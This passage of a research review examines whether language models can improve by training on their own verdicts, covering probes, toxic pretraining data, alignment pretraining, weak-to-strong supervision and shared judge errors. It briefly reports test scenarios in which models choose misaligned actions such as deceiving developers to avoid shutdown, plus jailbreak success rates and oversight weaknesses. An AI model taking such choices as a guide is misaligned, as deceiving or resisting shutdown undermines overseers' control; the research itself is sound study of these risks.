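Saturation alone does not establish an encoding ceiling, because lost diversity or a biased or overconfident judge can also stop progress while the model's representations still separate good answers from bad. An overconfident judge may accept whatever the policy now writes, so that $a$ and $b$ both approach 1 and the gap between them closes.

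Researchers could distinguish these causes by comparing the judge's ratings with people's once a run has saturated. Where people see differences in quality that the judge misses, researchers could try other wordings of the judging prompt, then train a probe on some of the human ratings and test it on the rest. They could also pair the judge from the start of the run with the policy from the end, and vice versa, to see whether the judging or the variety of answers had declined.

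| Result at saturation | Likely reason that progress stopped |
|---|---|
| People find little difference between the answers, but the final judge still sorts the starting model's answers well | Lost diversity |
| The starting judge sorts the final model's answers better than the final judge does | Bias or overconfidence acquired in training |
| People find clear differences, and a new prompt recovers them | A poor choice of prompt |
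| People find clear differences, and a probe recovers them but no prompt does | Elicitation limit |
| People find clear differences, and neither prompts nor a well-trained probe recover them | Encoding ceiling |

More than one of these could be true of the same run. An unlabelled probe like Maiya and colleagues' would give a better indication of what self-judging could still achieve than a labelled probe would.

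A result from Song and colleagues suggests that elicitation limits AI feedback. For Qwen-2 72B on GSM8K, three ways of asking for a verdict produced gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points. Keeping only the answers that passed all three checks raised the gap to 3.7 points. Most other combinations also beat the methods they combined, so a single prompt often misses part of what the model can tell about its answers. These measurements were made before repeated training, so they don't show how much of that information is left at saturation.

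### What is known for values

The researchers could detect these failures because most of the tasks have checkable answers. In He and colleagues' runs, the majority-vote reward was still rising as accuracy fell, so the researchers could not have seen the problem from the reward alone. A developer who trained a model for harmlessness on its own verdicts would see the score rise whether the run was succeeding or failing, and would need people to rate the answers to tell which. Majority voting would also be hard to apply, since two good refusals of the wifi request rarely use the same words and there is no final answer to count.

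The self-rewarding and meta-rewarding experiments come closer to values because they measure how helpful people or GPT-4 find an answer. They show that a model can become more helpful over several rounds, though ordinary self-rewarding was barely improving the 8B model by the fourth. They did not measure harmlessness. Yuan and colleagues left safety evaluation to later work but hoped that, as judging improved, later rounds would catch harmful answers that earlier ones had missed. Their judge's three-point gain in agreement with people offers only modest support for that hope, and it was measured on rankings of general quality.

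It is also unclear whether judging values is more like recalling facts or checking a calculation. Davidson and colleagues separate both from aesthetic judgment, where a model may recognise better writing than it can produce but researchers cannot measure success objectively. Judging whether an answer is considerate seems closest to aesthetic judgment, while knowing whether a custom forbids something is closer to knowing a fact. When the team replaced an invented fact with a new version and continued training, the models gave the new answer but still confirmed the old one as well. If norms behave the same way, a judge could approve answers that follow either the old norm or the new one. Repeated training on its verdicts would then do little to move the policy towards the new norm, even though the model had learned it.

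## Experiments that change the representations

Most experiments on the encoding ceiling measure a model's representations without trying to improve them. A more direct test is to improve how a model encodes a value and see whether the same later training then achieves more. Developers can attempt this by changing the text used to train a model before preference training. Preference training may also change the encoding, but Young's theory assumes the encoding is fixed.

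### Toxic text in pretraining

Developers often filter abusive text out of pretraining data. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) suspected that this filtering leaves a model with a poor concept of toxicity, which makes toxicity harder to suppress in later training.

Their argument starts from crowding. A network that represents more features than it has dimensions must give some of them overlapping directions. They define a feature's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other feature:

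$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \ne i} |\langle v_i, v_j \rangle|$$

Each $v$ is a feature's direction, scaled to length 1. If a feature's entanglement is near 1, suppressing it also disturbs another feature. In a toy network with 12 features and four dimensions, features that were rare in the training data were the most entangled. As they became more common, their entanglement fell towards the average of the other features, about 0.8. Toxicity might be a rare feature in a model trained on filtered text.

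The main experiment used Olmo-1B, a small open model. The team trained versions of it on a fixed amount of filtered web text and added enough posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum full of abuse, to make up 0% to 25% of the data, in five-point steps. To measure how well the 0% and 25% models encoded toxicity, they ran 8,960 statements with human toxicity labels through both and trained a linear probe on each attention head, one of the components that carry information between tokens. The probes were about 0.9 percentage points more accurate on average in the 25% model (95% interval 0.67 to 1.18), and more of its heads had highly accurate probes.

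The team then steered the models by shifting the activations of 30 heads away from toxicity as each model wrote, at three different strengths. An automatic classifier scored the toxicity of the text from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts. The last column of the table gives the model's loss on ordinary web text, which rises when steering damages its general ability.

| Pretraining data | Steering | ToxiGen prompts | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
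|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% toxic | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Training on toxic data made the unsteered model more toxic and the steered model less toxic. The fairest comparison is between settings with similar losses. Medium steering of the toxic-data model gave about the same loss as strong steering of the clean model, with less than half the toxicity on ToxiGen but no improvement on RealToxicityPrompts. The lowest toxicity scores came with a considerably higher loss, 3.23. Above 10% toxic data, toxicity after steering rose again, though it stayed below the clean model's.

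Strong steering also made the models harder to jailbreak with automatically generated prompts. The attacks succeeded on 38.5% of 200 requests for the toxic-data model and 46% for the clean one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The result most relevant to AI feedback comes from DPO training on UltraFeedback, a public set of preferences stated by an AI model. After DPO, the model with clean pretraining scored 38.9 on ToxiGen and 29.7 on RealToxicityPrompts. The model with 10% toxic data scored 27.5 and 13.0, at almost the same loss. Both models had the same preference data, so the difference must come from what the models had learned in pretraining. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers showed the same pattern, but much more weakly.

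We would expect this if better encoding raised the benefit of feedback, but the experiment doesn't isolate encoding. The team compared probes only at 0% and 25% toxic data, while the best results came at 10% to 15%. Toxic data also widens the range of answers a policy gives. With normally distributed qualities and the best possible judge, training moves the average by $\lambda\rho^2\sigma_S^2$. If the spread $\sigma_S$ grows by 20%, the average moves 44% further even if $\rho$ stays the same. Probing at every share of toxic data and measuring the spread of toxicity in each starting policy's answers would help separate the two explanations.

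### Documents about well-behaved AI systems

Developers can also add text that describes good behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied the text about AI in their training data. They trained one version on the usual web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained two more on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved well in one version's documents and badly in the other's.

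The team then asked each model, in the role of an AI assistant, to choose between an action aligned with its developers' intentions and a misaligned one, such as deceiving them to avoid a shutdown. There were two sets of questions, and the synthetic documents covered scenarios like those in only one of them.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, covered scenarios | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
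|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The benefit persisted after fine-tuning and DPO. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Most of the benefit remained when the team added the documents only in the last 1% of training. The average score on seven capability benchmarks fell by two to four points, with larger losses on some of them.

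Tice and colleagues measured only behaviour, so their results don't show that the models encoded values any better. The documents may simply have taught the models that AI assistants make the aligned choice. In Young's terms, that would turn the generation direction $w$ towards $v^*$ without changing $\rho$. The timing supports this reading, because the models already behaved better before any preference training, whereas toxic data made Olmo worse at first and helped only after steering or further training.

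Novels rewritten to include a kind AI companion worked far less well than short texts about specific dilemmas. The team suggests this may be largely because the short texts resembled the test questions. The questions were simple two-way choices, since models of this size cannot handle realistic tasks as agents.

### The case for filtering

The filtered model made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered one in both sets of scenarios, which is some evidence that removing bad examples helps. But its filter removed most text about AI, not just the negative part. Tice and colleagues report that adding good examples worked much better than filtering. Doing both worked about as well as adding good examples alone.

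They also report a result similar to that of the toxic-data experiment. After fine-tuning and DPO, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered model. They suggest that early exposure to a behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. If so, filtering could make a model harder to correct even though it improves initial behaviour.

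The case for filtering is stronger when the aim is to keep a model ignorant of a topic. Tice and colleagues cite evidence that thorough filtering can keep a model from learning particular technical topics. They suggest that developers might want to remove detailed descriptions of how people monitor a model's reasoning. But a model that judges harmlessness must be able to recognise harm. Li and colleagues found that Olmo's ability to detect toxic text improved steadily as the share of 4chan data in its pretraining rose. They did not use the models as judges, so we don't yet know whether a judge pretrained on unfiltered data would give better feedback.

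### Teaching a model its rules before fine-tuning

A more targeted approach is alignment midtraining, in which developers continue pretraining a model on documents about the values or rules they want it to follow, before fine-tuning it on examples. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues tested how well the effects last. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns each trading run to one of several competing crews. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow an egalitarian charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then fine-tuned all the models on 8,192 worked examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice of crew.

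When the two motives later conflicted, GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, followed whichever one its training text had described. The charter version followed the charter 90% of the time. When the team repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13%. But this version could still recite the charter's clauses, and it stated a preference for rules over profit about as often as the original did.

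The models learned only partly to follow rules that the examples never demonstrated. The charter documents raised compliance with such rules from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced demonstrations of those rules in the documents with general descriptions. These results bear on Young's prediction that AI feedback will fail for norms that pretraining hardly covers. Developers could add documents about a neglected norm, but describing the norm may not be enough to make a model follow it.

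Reinforcement learning weakened the effect further. On Gemma 4 26B, the charter documents raised compliance by 34 points after ordinary fine-tuning but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted phrases from the charter but still chose the profitable crew.

Baines and colleagues used no probes in their main experiments, so they too measured behaviour, not encoding. Still, a model that recites a rule and breaks it has clearly stored something about the rule that doesn't determine its actions, so better knowledge of a value need not improve behaviour. The team didn't test whether AI feedback could close the gap between knowing a rule and following it, because people had specified the correct answers in advance and no model judged its own choices. The setting is also artificial, and the team ran most conditions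 only once.

Their review of earlier work describes conflicting results. Researchers at Anthropic found that training on documents about Claude's constitution improved its behaviour on agent tasks that fine-tuning had not covered, and that the improvement could persist through reinforcement learning. Researchers at OpenAI found that such effects tended to disappear when a model learned to reason, and they saw no clear benefit in more realistic tests.

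### What DPO did to toxicity in GPT-2

If preference training only connects existing representations to the output, a model should still contain its old features after training. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, an early study of DPO, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, kept its old features.

Each layer of GPT-2 contains thousands of units. Each unit has a key vector, which determines when it responds, and a value vector, which it then adds to the model's activations. Researchers trained a probe to detect toxicity in online comments, then looked for value vectors that pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. Many of these made insults and obscenities more likely. Subtracting one of them from the last layer reduced the average toxicity of GPT-2's continuations from 0.453 to 0.305 on a scale from 0 to 1.

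They then trained GPT-2 with DPO on about 6,000 pairs. GPT-2 had written both continuations in each pair, one normally and one while they used the probe to push it towards toxicity. Toxicity fell to 0.208, but the toxic vectors barely changed. Across the whole model, the weights before and after training had a cosine similarity above 0.99. Many tiny changes in the earlier layers together shifted the activations, so the toxic units responded less often. When they multiplied the keys of seven toxic units by ten, toxicity returned to 0.458.

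DPO had thus bypassed the toxic features without removing them. Training did shift the activations, which strictly contradicts Young's assumption that the vectors $h$ stay fixed. But if training adds the same vector to every $h$, the differences between answers don't change, and neither does $\rho$. The shift in GPT-2 was fairly consistent across prompts that provoke toxicity. The team did not test whether it was as consistent elsewhere or compare probe accuracy before and after training.

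The experiment also resembles Young's account in that the preference data came from a direction in GPT-2's own activations, and training made the model's ordinary output reflect that direction. However, the direction was found using human labels, so the training signal did not come purely from the model itself.

### Six training methods compared

More recent evidence suggests that preference training can change how readable a model's preferences are, and the effect depends on the method. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained three open models with six methods on versions of UltraFeedback. The methods were DPO, two forms of reinforcement learning (PPO and GRPO), two preference-learning methods that need no reference model (SimPO and ORPO), and KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad.

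At every layer, they subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the preferred one and trained a linear probe on the differences. The table gives accuracy at the best layer, with the layer number in brackets.

| Training method | SmolLM3 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% (19) | 84.4% (11) | 89.0% (24) |
| PPO | 76.6% (18) | 84.7% (11) | 89.0% (22) |
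| SimPO | 76.6% (18) | 84.6% (11) | 89.1% (24) |
| DPO | 76.7% (18) | 80.3% (13) | 84.7% (20) |
| ORPO | 76.9% (18) | 78.6% (25) | 85.4% (22) |
| GRPO | 81.8% (19) | 94.6% (13) | 94.8% (20) |
| KTO | 92.2% (22) | 95.8% (24) | 97.0% (25) |

PPO and SimPO left accuracy almost unchanged. DPO and ORPO lowered it in Llama and Qwen, while GRPO and KTO raised it in all three models. To look for the cause, Sinha and colleagues trained networks that used one shared set of features to describe each model before and after training. They concluded that DPO had rotated features away from their original directions and that ORPO had weakened them. This part of the evidence is weak because about 95% of the features in these networks never activated.

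The probe results also warrant some caution. Each pair of answers produced two mirrored rows of data, the same arrangement that inflated the accuracy of Kirin's linear probe. Sinha and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation but do not say whether they kept both rows of each pair in the same fold.

The probing pairs also came from the "corresponding" version of UltraFeedback, which seems to mean the version used to train each model. KTO had its own version, so its high scores may partly reflect easier data. GRPO and PPO shared a version, so the choice of dataset would not explain why GRPO improved and PPO did not. The paper attributes KTO's success to a heavier penalty for bad answers, but its listed settings weight good and bad answers equally.

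Making preferences easier for a probe to read did not lead to better answers. Another model scored the answers out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. KTO raised the probe's accuracy on Llama by 11 points, but Llama's score barely changed, from 6.33 before training to 6.31. DPO lowered the probe's accuracy and slightly raised the score, to 6.45. After ORPO, Llama's score fell to 2.12, while the probe still reached 78.6% accuracy. Developers therefore cannot assume that training which makes a value direction easier to detect also improves the policy.

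All three models had already learned to follow instructions before the experiment, so it cannot show how the preference directions first formed. The labels also came from outside the models, so the experiment does not show what happens when a model trains on its own verdicts.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether long reinforcement learning can give a language model new abilities or only makes it use rare abilities more often. This matters for Young's theory because a model that gains new abilities may also gain new ways to represent quality, which would raise its ceiling.

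A simple test is to compare the starting and trained models over many attempts at each problem. If the starting model eventually solves everything the trained model can, training has probably made existing solutions more frequent. But the test can miss rare solutions. If the starting model finds a solution once in 10,000 attempts, 256 attempts will include it only 2.5% of the time. Training that makes the solution common would then look as if it had created the ability.

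In self-training experiments by Song's and Sun's teams, where the rewards came from the model itself, training made a correct answer less likely to appear among many attempts. This suggests that training did not add new abilities. Zhang, Cheng and Chu's results suggest the same for rewards based on correct answers, which come from outside the model. On their Qwen3 models, a penalty on length alone worked about as well as those rewards, so most of the improvement probably came from better use of abilities the models already had.

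AlphaZero is the clearest evidence that training with rewards can add to a model's representations, because it had no human games to imitate and its ability cannot have come from pretraining. But its reward came from the rules of the game, not from its own judgment. A language model could similarly learn from a program that checks its proofs or code. New abilities learned this way would show that a model's representations can grow, but not that judging its own outputs makes them grow.

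### Treating representations as fixed

It seems reasonable to assume that a single round of light preference training leaves a model's representations roughly fixed. GPT-2's toxic features remained after DPO, and PPO and SimPO barely changed what probes could detect in three newer models. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites related findings that fine-tuning mostly alters a model's later layers and that behaviour learned in pretraining is harder to erase than behaviour learned in fine-tuning.

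Liu and colleagues fine-tuned base models on 5,000 synthetic answers for each value, and the value directions they had measured beforehand partly predicted the side effects. This also suggests that what a model has encoded before training shapes what training achieves.

The approximation is less safe over several rounds, because the trained model becomes the next judge and small changes can accumulate. If we take Sinha and colleagues' probe accuracies at face value, a round of DPO lowered Llama's $\rho$ from 0.88 to 0.81, which by Young's formula would raise the minimum regret in the next round by more than half. With GRPO, $\rho$ would instead rise to 0.99 and the minimum regret would fall nearly to zero. Young's theory gives the limit for a given representation but doesn't predict which of these changes will occur.

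The toxic-data experiment suggests that developers can move the ceiling more deliberately by adding human-written text to pretraining. It is still unknown whether training on a model's own verdicts can do the same. To find out, researchers would have to run the same probe on the same human-labelled pairs after every round of self-generated preference training, with a control run using random verdicts. If the probe's accuracy rose more than it did in the control run, that would mean self-judging had improved the encoding that is supposed to limit it.

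## Can the trained model become better than its judge?

A judge that picks the better answer in 70% of pairs can train a policy that is right in more than 70%. We can compare their competence by how often each favours the better answer. For the judge, this is the share of its individual verdicts that pick the better answer. For the policy, it is the share of pairs in which training raised the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. The policy overtakes the judge if it avoids more of the judge's errors than it adds of its own.

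### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Suppose the judge gives five verdicts on the same pair, each independently right with probability 0.7. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which has probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.7^k\,0.3^{5-k} = 0.837$$

With 25 verdicts the figure is 98%. Training can do the same without having the judge label any pair twice. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs of responses, each containing a refusal and instructions for breaking into someone's account, and the judge prefers the refusal 70% of the time, with random errors. About 300 of the labels are wrong. A reward model fitted to all of them still learns to score refusals higher, so it ranks all 1,000 pairs correctly.

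This works only if the judge's errors are random. If the judge is always wrong on 20% of pairs, perhaps because the harm depends on a custom it doesn't know about, no number of votes can raise its accuracy above 80%. If its overall accuracy is 70%, it is right 87.5% of the time on the remaining pairs. Five votes raise overall accuracy to 78.7%, and further votes add little. In general, adding votes moves accuracy toward the share of pairs on which the judge is right more often than wrong, because voting makes errors more likely on the pairs it usually gets wrong.

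Real judges mostly repeat their errors when they judge the same pair again. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives the model's accuracy on RewardBench with one verdict per pair and with a majority vote of six. The last column is the calculated accuracy of a majority vote if the six verdicts were independent, counting a tie as half right.

| Type of pair | One verdict | Majority of six | If errors were independent |
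|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.9% | 96.9% | 100.0% |
| Hard chat | 79.8% | 82.6% | 94.1% |
| Safety | 87.0% | 89.5% | 98.2% |
| Reasoning | 84.3% | 89.2% | 97.0% |
| Average | 87.0% | 89.6% | 97.3% |

Voting removed about a fifth of the errors. It would have removed about four-fifths if the verdicts had been independent. Some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the benchmark's labels, which voting cannot correct. Reasoning improved most, losing almost a third of its errors, while safety lost a fifth. Calculation mistakes may well differ between attempts, whereas a mistaken view of what is harmful would tend to recur.

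The same is true of Mukherjee and Sitaram's less accurate judges. Taking the majority of five verdicts raised accuracy by 1.3 points, but would have raised it by about six if the errors had been independent.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

The best-known experiments on models that surpass their teachers come from OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know whether people could supervise systems more capable than themselves, and put a small model in the place of the people. They fine-tuned this supervisor on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels and treated its accuracy as the ceiling. They then calculated how much of the gap the student had closed:

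$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. The team used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest.

| Task | Share recovered with ordinary fine-tuning | What helped |
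|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% across small gaps | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
| Preferences between chatbot answers | About 10%, almost never over 20% | First fine-tuning the student on the answers, without the preferences |

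Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, even though they were trained to copy their supervisors' labels. With unlimited data, a student that fitted those labels perfectly would reproduce every mistake and recover nothing. The students did copy some mistakes. When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. But larger students agreed with the supervisor's errors less often than smaller students did. The confidence reward helped by letting the student disagree with its labels. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median share recovered on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

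The preference data came from the comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models, so the third row of the table is the closest to AI feedback, and it has the weakest results. Burns and colleagues don't settle why, but they did find that the student's representations mattered. When they first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and answers, without showing it which answers people had preferred, the share recovered rose by about 10 to 20 points. Young's theory predicts this if the extra text made quality easier to read from the student's activations. The student may also have learned new things from the text, because some of the answers could have come from people or stronger models.

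Another of their experiments bears on whether training on imperfect verdicts can improve a model's encoding. On a selection of the language benchmarks, linear probes trained on correct labels scored 72% on the original student's last layer and 78% after the student had been fine-tuned on the supervisor's labels. Fine-tuning the whole student on correct labels gave 82%. Training on flawed labels had therefore made the correct answers easier to read from the last layer, which can't happen in Young's model because it holds the vectors fixed. But the supervisor had learned from correct labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on a model's own untrained verdicts would have the same effect.

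Burns and colleagues measured the accuracy of reward models but did not train policies with them, and they list testing the models under optimisation as future work. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) applies their design to reward models tested on preferences that differ from those in the training data. As the title indicates, gains on data like the training data can fail to carry over.

### Which errors the student copies

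Whether a student inherits an error depends on whether it can represent that error. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, make this precise with the same simplification that Young uses, a linear function on top of fixed representations. Let $y$ be the list of correct labels for $n$ examples. Let $P_w$ keep the part of any such list that the weak supervisor can express with the main features of its representation, and let $P_s$ do the same for the strong student. They compare the student's predictions with those it would make after training on correct labels, and show that the average squared difference is approximately

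$$\left\| P_s\,(I - P_w)\,\frac{y}{\sqrt{n}} \right\|^2$$

The factor $(I - P_w)$ leaves what the supervisor cannot express, which causes its errors. $P_s$ then picks out the part of those errors that the student can express, which is the only part that does lasting damage.

Their example has a single number $y$ to predict, drawn from a standard normal distribution. The student's representation contains $y$ itself. The supervisor's contains only a noisy version,

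$$q = \sqrt{0.6}\,y + \sqrt{0.4}\,\zeta$$

where $\zeta$ is independent noise. The supervisor's best prediction is $\sqrt{0.6}\,q$, or $0.6y + 0.49\zeta$, with an average squared error of 0.4. The student has no feature that tracks $\zeta$, so the noise cancels over many examples and the student learns to predict $0.6y$. Its error is 0.16. It inherits the supervisor's tendency to underestimate extreme values, because it can express that, and it loses the rest. This holds even if the student has enough spare features to memorise the supervisor's label for every training example, because what it memorises has no effect on new ones.

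The improvement would be even larger for preferences, because ranking two answers only requires knowing which is better, and $0.6y$ always orders them correctly. By the formula for agreement on pairs, the supervisor would rank 78% of pairs correctly, while the student would rank all of them correctly.

Xue and colleagues also turned the theory into a measure of how well a supervisor suits a student, calculated from the two models' representations without any labels. They tested it with 150 small transformers on predicting molecular properties, and with 52 language models on five language tasks. The measure correlated strongly with the student's error, even when they fine-tuned entire language models, which allowed the representations to change. Part of the correlation may come from choosing the measure's adjustable settings well. None of the tasks involved judging values.

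### When judge and policy are the same model

In self-generated preference training, the student and the supervisor have the same representation. If we replace the student's $y$ with the supervisor's $q$ in the example, the student fits $\sqrt{0.6}\,q$ exactly and its error is 0.4, the same as the supervisor's. The theorem gives the same result because $P_s(I-P_w)$ is zero when $P_s$ and $P_w$ are the same projection. Training on the supervisor's labels then works as well as training on correct ones, but the supervisor has already learned from correct labels with that representation, so the student does no better than the supervisor.

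*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses a different approach to show that, under certain assumptions, a student beats its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. In the example from Xue and colleagues, the student's gain of 0.24 equals its average squared disagreement with the supervisor. If a policy learns to agree completely with its judge, the guaranteed gain is zero.

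A prompted judge differs from these supervisors because nobody has fitted it to correct labels. The policy can still avoid the random part of the judge's errors. Suppose a judge has $\rho = 0.8$ and $\cos\theta = 0.9$, and random variation lowers the accuracy of its single verdicts to 70%. Training on many verdicts averages out the variation and leaves a correlation of 0.72, so the policy ranks 76% of pairs correctly. The best possible reading of the same representation would rank 80% correctly, which is the encoding ceiling. The policy therefore becomes more accurate than the judge's single verdicts, but it stays below this ceiling because it learns the judge's average opinion.

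Even within one model, the judge's vector differs slightly from the policy's. The judge reads a constitution, two answers and perhaps its own reasoning, while the policy sees only the request and what it has written so far. Errors that depend on the judge's extra context should cancel out. One example is position bias, such as a preference for whichever answer came second. If developers shuffle the answers, their order is unrelated to their content, and the policy never sees the order, so it can't learn this preference. But it can easily learn a preference for longer answers, because length is a property of the answer itself.

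Lee and colleagues' reward models fit this account. The extra-small judge often chose a response by its position, and the reward model trained on its labels agreed with people more often than the labels did. The large judge was less sensitive to position, and its reward model agreed with people less often than its labels did. The comparison is loose because the labels were tested only on pairs where annotators were highly confident.

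*Grad2Reward* (2026) offers some evidence that using the same model as judge reduces performance only a little. Its policy, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, did nearly as well with itself as the judge as with judges of 7 to 30 billion parameters, on four benchmarks of medical, scientific and research questions. Lee and colleagues likewise found that a larger judge helped only a little. This could mean that the small judge was good enough, or that the policy couldn't make use of better feedback. *Grad2Reward* doesn't show whether the policy became better than its judge, because the benchmarks scored the policy's answers and not the judge's verdicts.

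### Different models, similar mistakes

If a shared representation is the problem, a different model could serve as the judge. How much this helps depends on how different its mistakes are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this on multiple-choice questions. Accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. So the team subtracted the agreement expected by chance:

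$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models choose the same option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is that probability for independent models of the same accuracy. A value of zero means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and higher values mean they share more mistakes.

They then repeated the weak-to-strong design with four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters, three students of 7 to 9 billion, and 15 language tasks. Students gained more on tasks where their mistakes were less like the supervisor's (correlation −0.85). Much of that correlation reflected the accuracy gap between the two models. With the gap held constant, the correlation weakened to −0.35, which is still statistically significant.

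| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

The students recovered a little under half the gap, by the measure that Burns and colleagues introduced. Goel and colleagues argue that more is possible, because the supervisor also knows things that the student doesn't. They looked at questions that the supervisor got right but the student trained on correct labels got wrong. The student trained on the supervisor's labels got 42.2% of these right. They attribute this entirely to knowledge passed on by the supervisor, which probably overstates the supervisor's contribution. Two training runs of the same model can also disagree on hard questions, and a second run on correct labels would have shown how often.

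When the supervisor was wrong but the student trained on correct labels was right, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 71.9% of the time. Most of those correct answers must have come from knowledge the student already had.

In a second experiment, nine judges decided whether free-text answers from 39 models were correct, without seeing the solutions. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the team controlled for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of answers from the small Qwen2.5 7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%). Using a judge from outside the policy's family therefore doesn't guarantee that the judge's errors are independent of the policy's.

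Changing judges may also become less useful over time. Goel and colleagues found that among 130 models on a public leaderboard, the more capable ones had more mistakes in common, even when they came from different developers. Liu and colleagues' work on value directions suggests the same could be true of values. Goel and colleagues' evidence is correlational, as they note, and covers only questions with a correct option.

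### Bringing in information from outside

To remove errors that the judge and the policy share, developers need a signal that doesn't come from the model's own judgments. The most reliable signal comes from checks that a program can perform, such as running code against tests or comparing a sum with its known result. These checks also produce errors, but the errors have little connection with what the model rates as plausible.

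For most requests, a program can check only part of the answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) therefore splits the standard for each answer into criteria. Each criterion has a description and a weight, and is marked as essential or additional. If a program can extract the relevant content and compare it with a known target, such as an option letter or a time, the criterion is labeled with that program. A model that can interpret language judges the rest. The model that drafts the criteria may use only the checking programs permitted for the task, so that it doesn't assign a program to a criterion the program can't assess.

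This confines the judge's shared errors to criteria that need interpretation, but those are most of what matters for values. A program could check that an answer to the wifi request doesn't name any hacking tool on a list, but not that a refusal is considerate. During training, the policy can still exploit the judge's mistakes on the criteria that need interpretation.

A tool such as a search engine can give the judge a fact it lacks, such as the custom that makes a request harmful. Longer reasoning adds no new facts, but it can help the judge apply what it already knows. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes how developers first prompted judges to write out their reasons, then fine-tuned them on examples, and more recently trained them with reinforcement learning on verdicts that can be checked. In this last method, the outside information comes from the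 answers used to check the verdicts.

Human labels remain the most direct remedy for errors about values, but people need to label some pairs chosen at random, including those on which the judge's repeated verdicts all agree. Labeling only the pairs on which the verdicts disagree would save money, but it would mostly catch random errors, which averaging would remove anyway. It would miss the pairs on which the judge is consistently wrong, because its verdicts on those agree. If a judge is always wrong on 20% of pairs, 100 random labels would reveal about 20 of these errors on average, enough to show that something is wrong.

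### What developers report

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 partly on the model's own judgments. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the company used external tools to check answers in areas such as coding and math. For open-ended requests, it used the *Constitutional AI* approach, with the model's own votes as feedback. The report says this significantly improved the model in subjective evaluations, and that adding more constitutional inputs steered it toward the constitution.

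DeepSeek-V3 did better than the previous model, DeepSeek-V2.5, on two benchmarks judged by GPT-4 Turbo. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 70.0%, compared with 50.5%, and its Arena-Hard score was 85.5, compared with 76.2. But the two models differ in far more than their feedback, and the report doesn't include a version of DeepSeek-V3 trained without the votes. We therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the votes, or whether feedback from another judge would have worked better.

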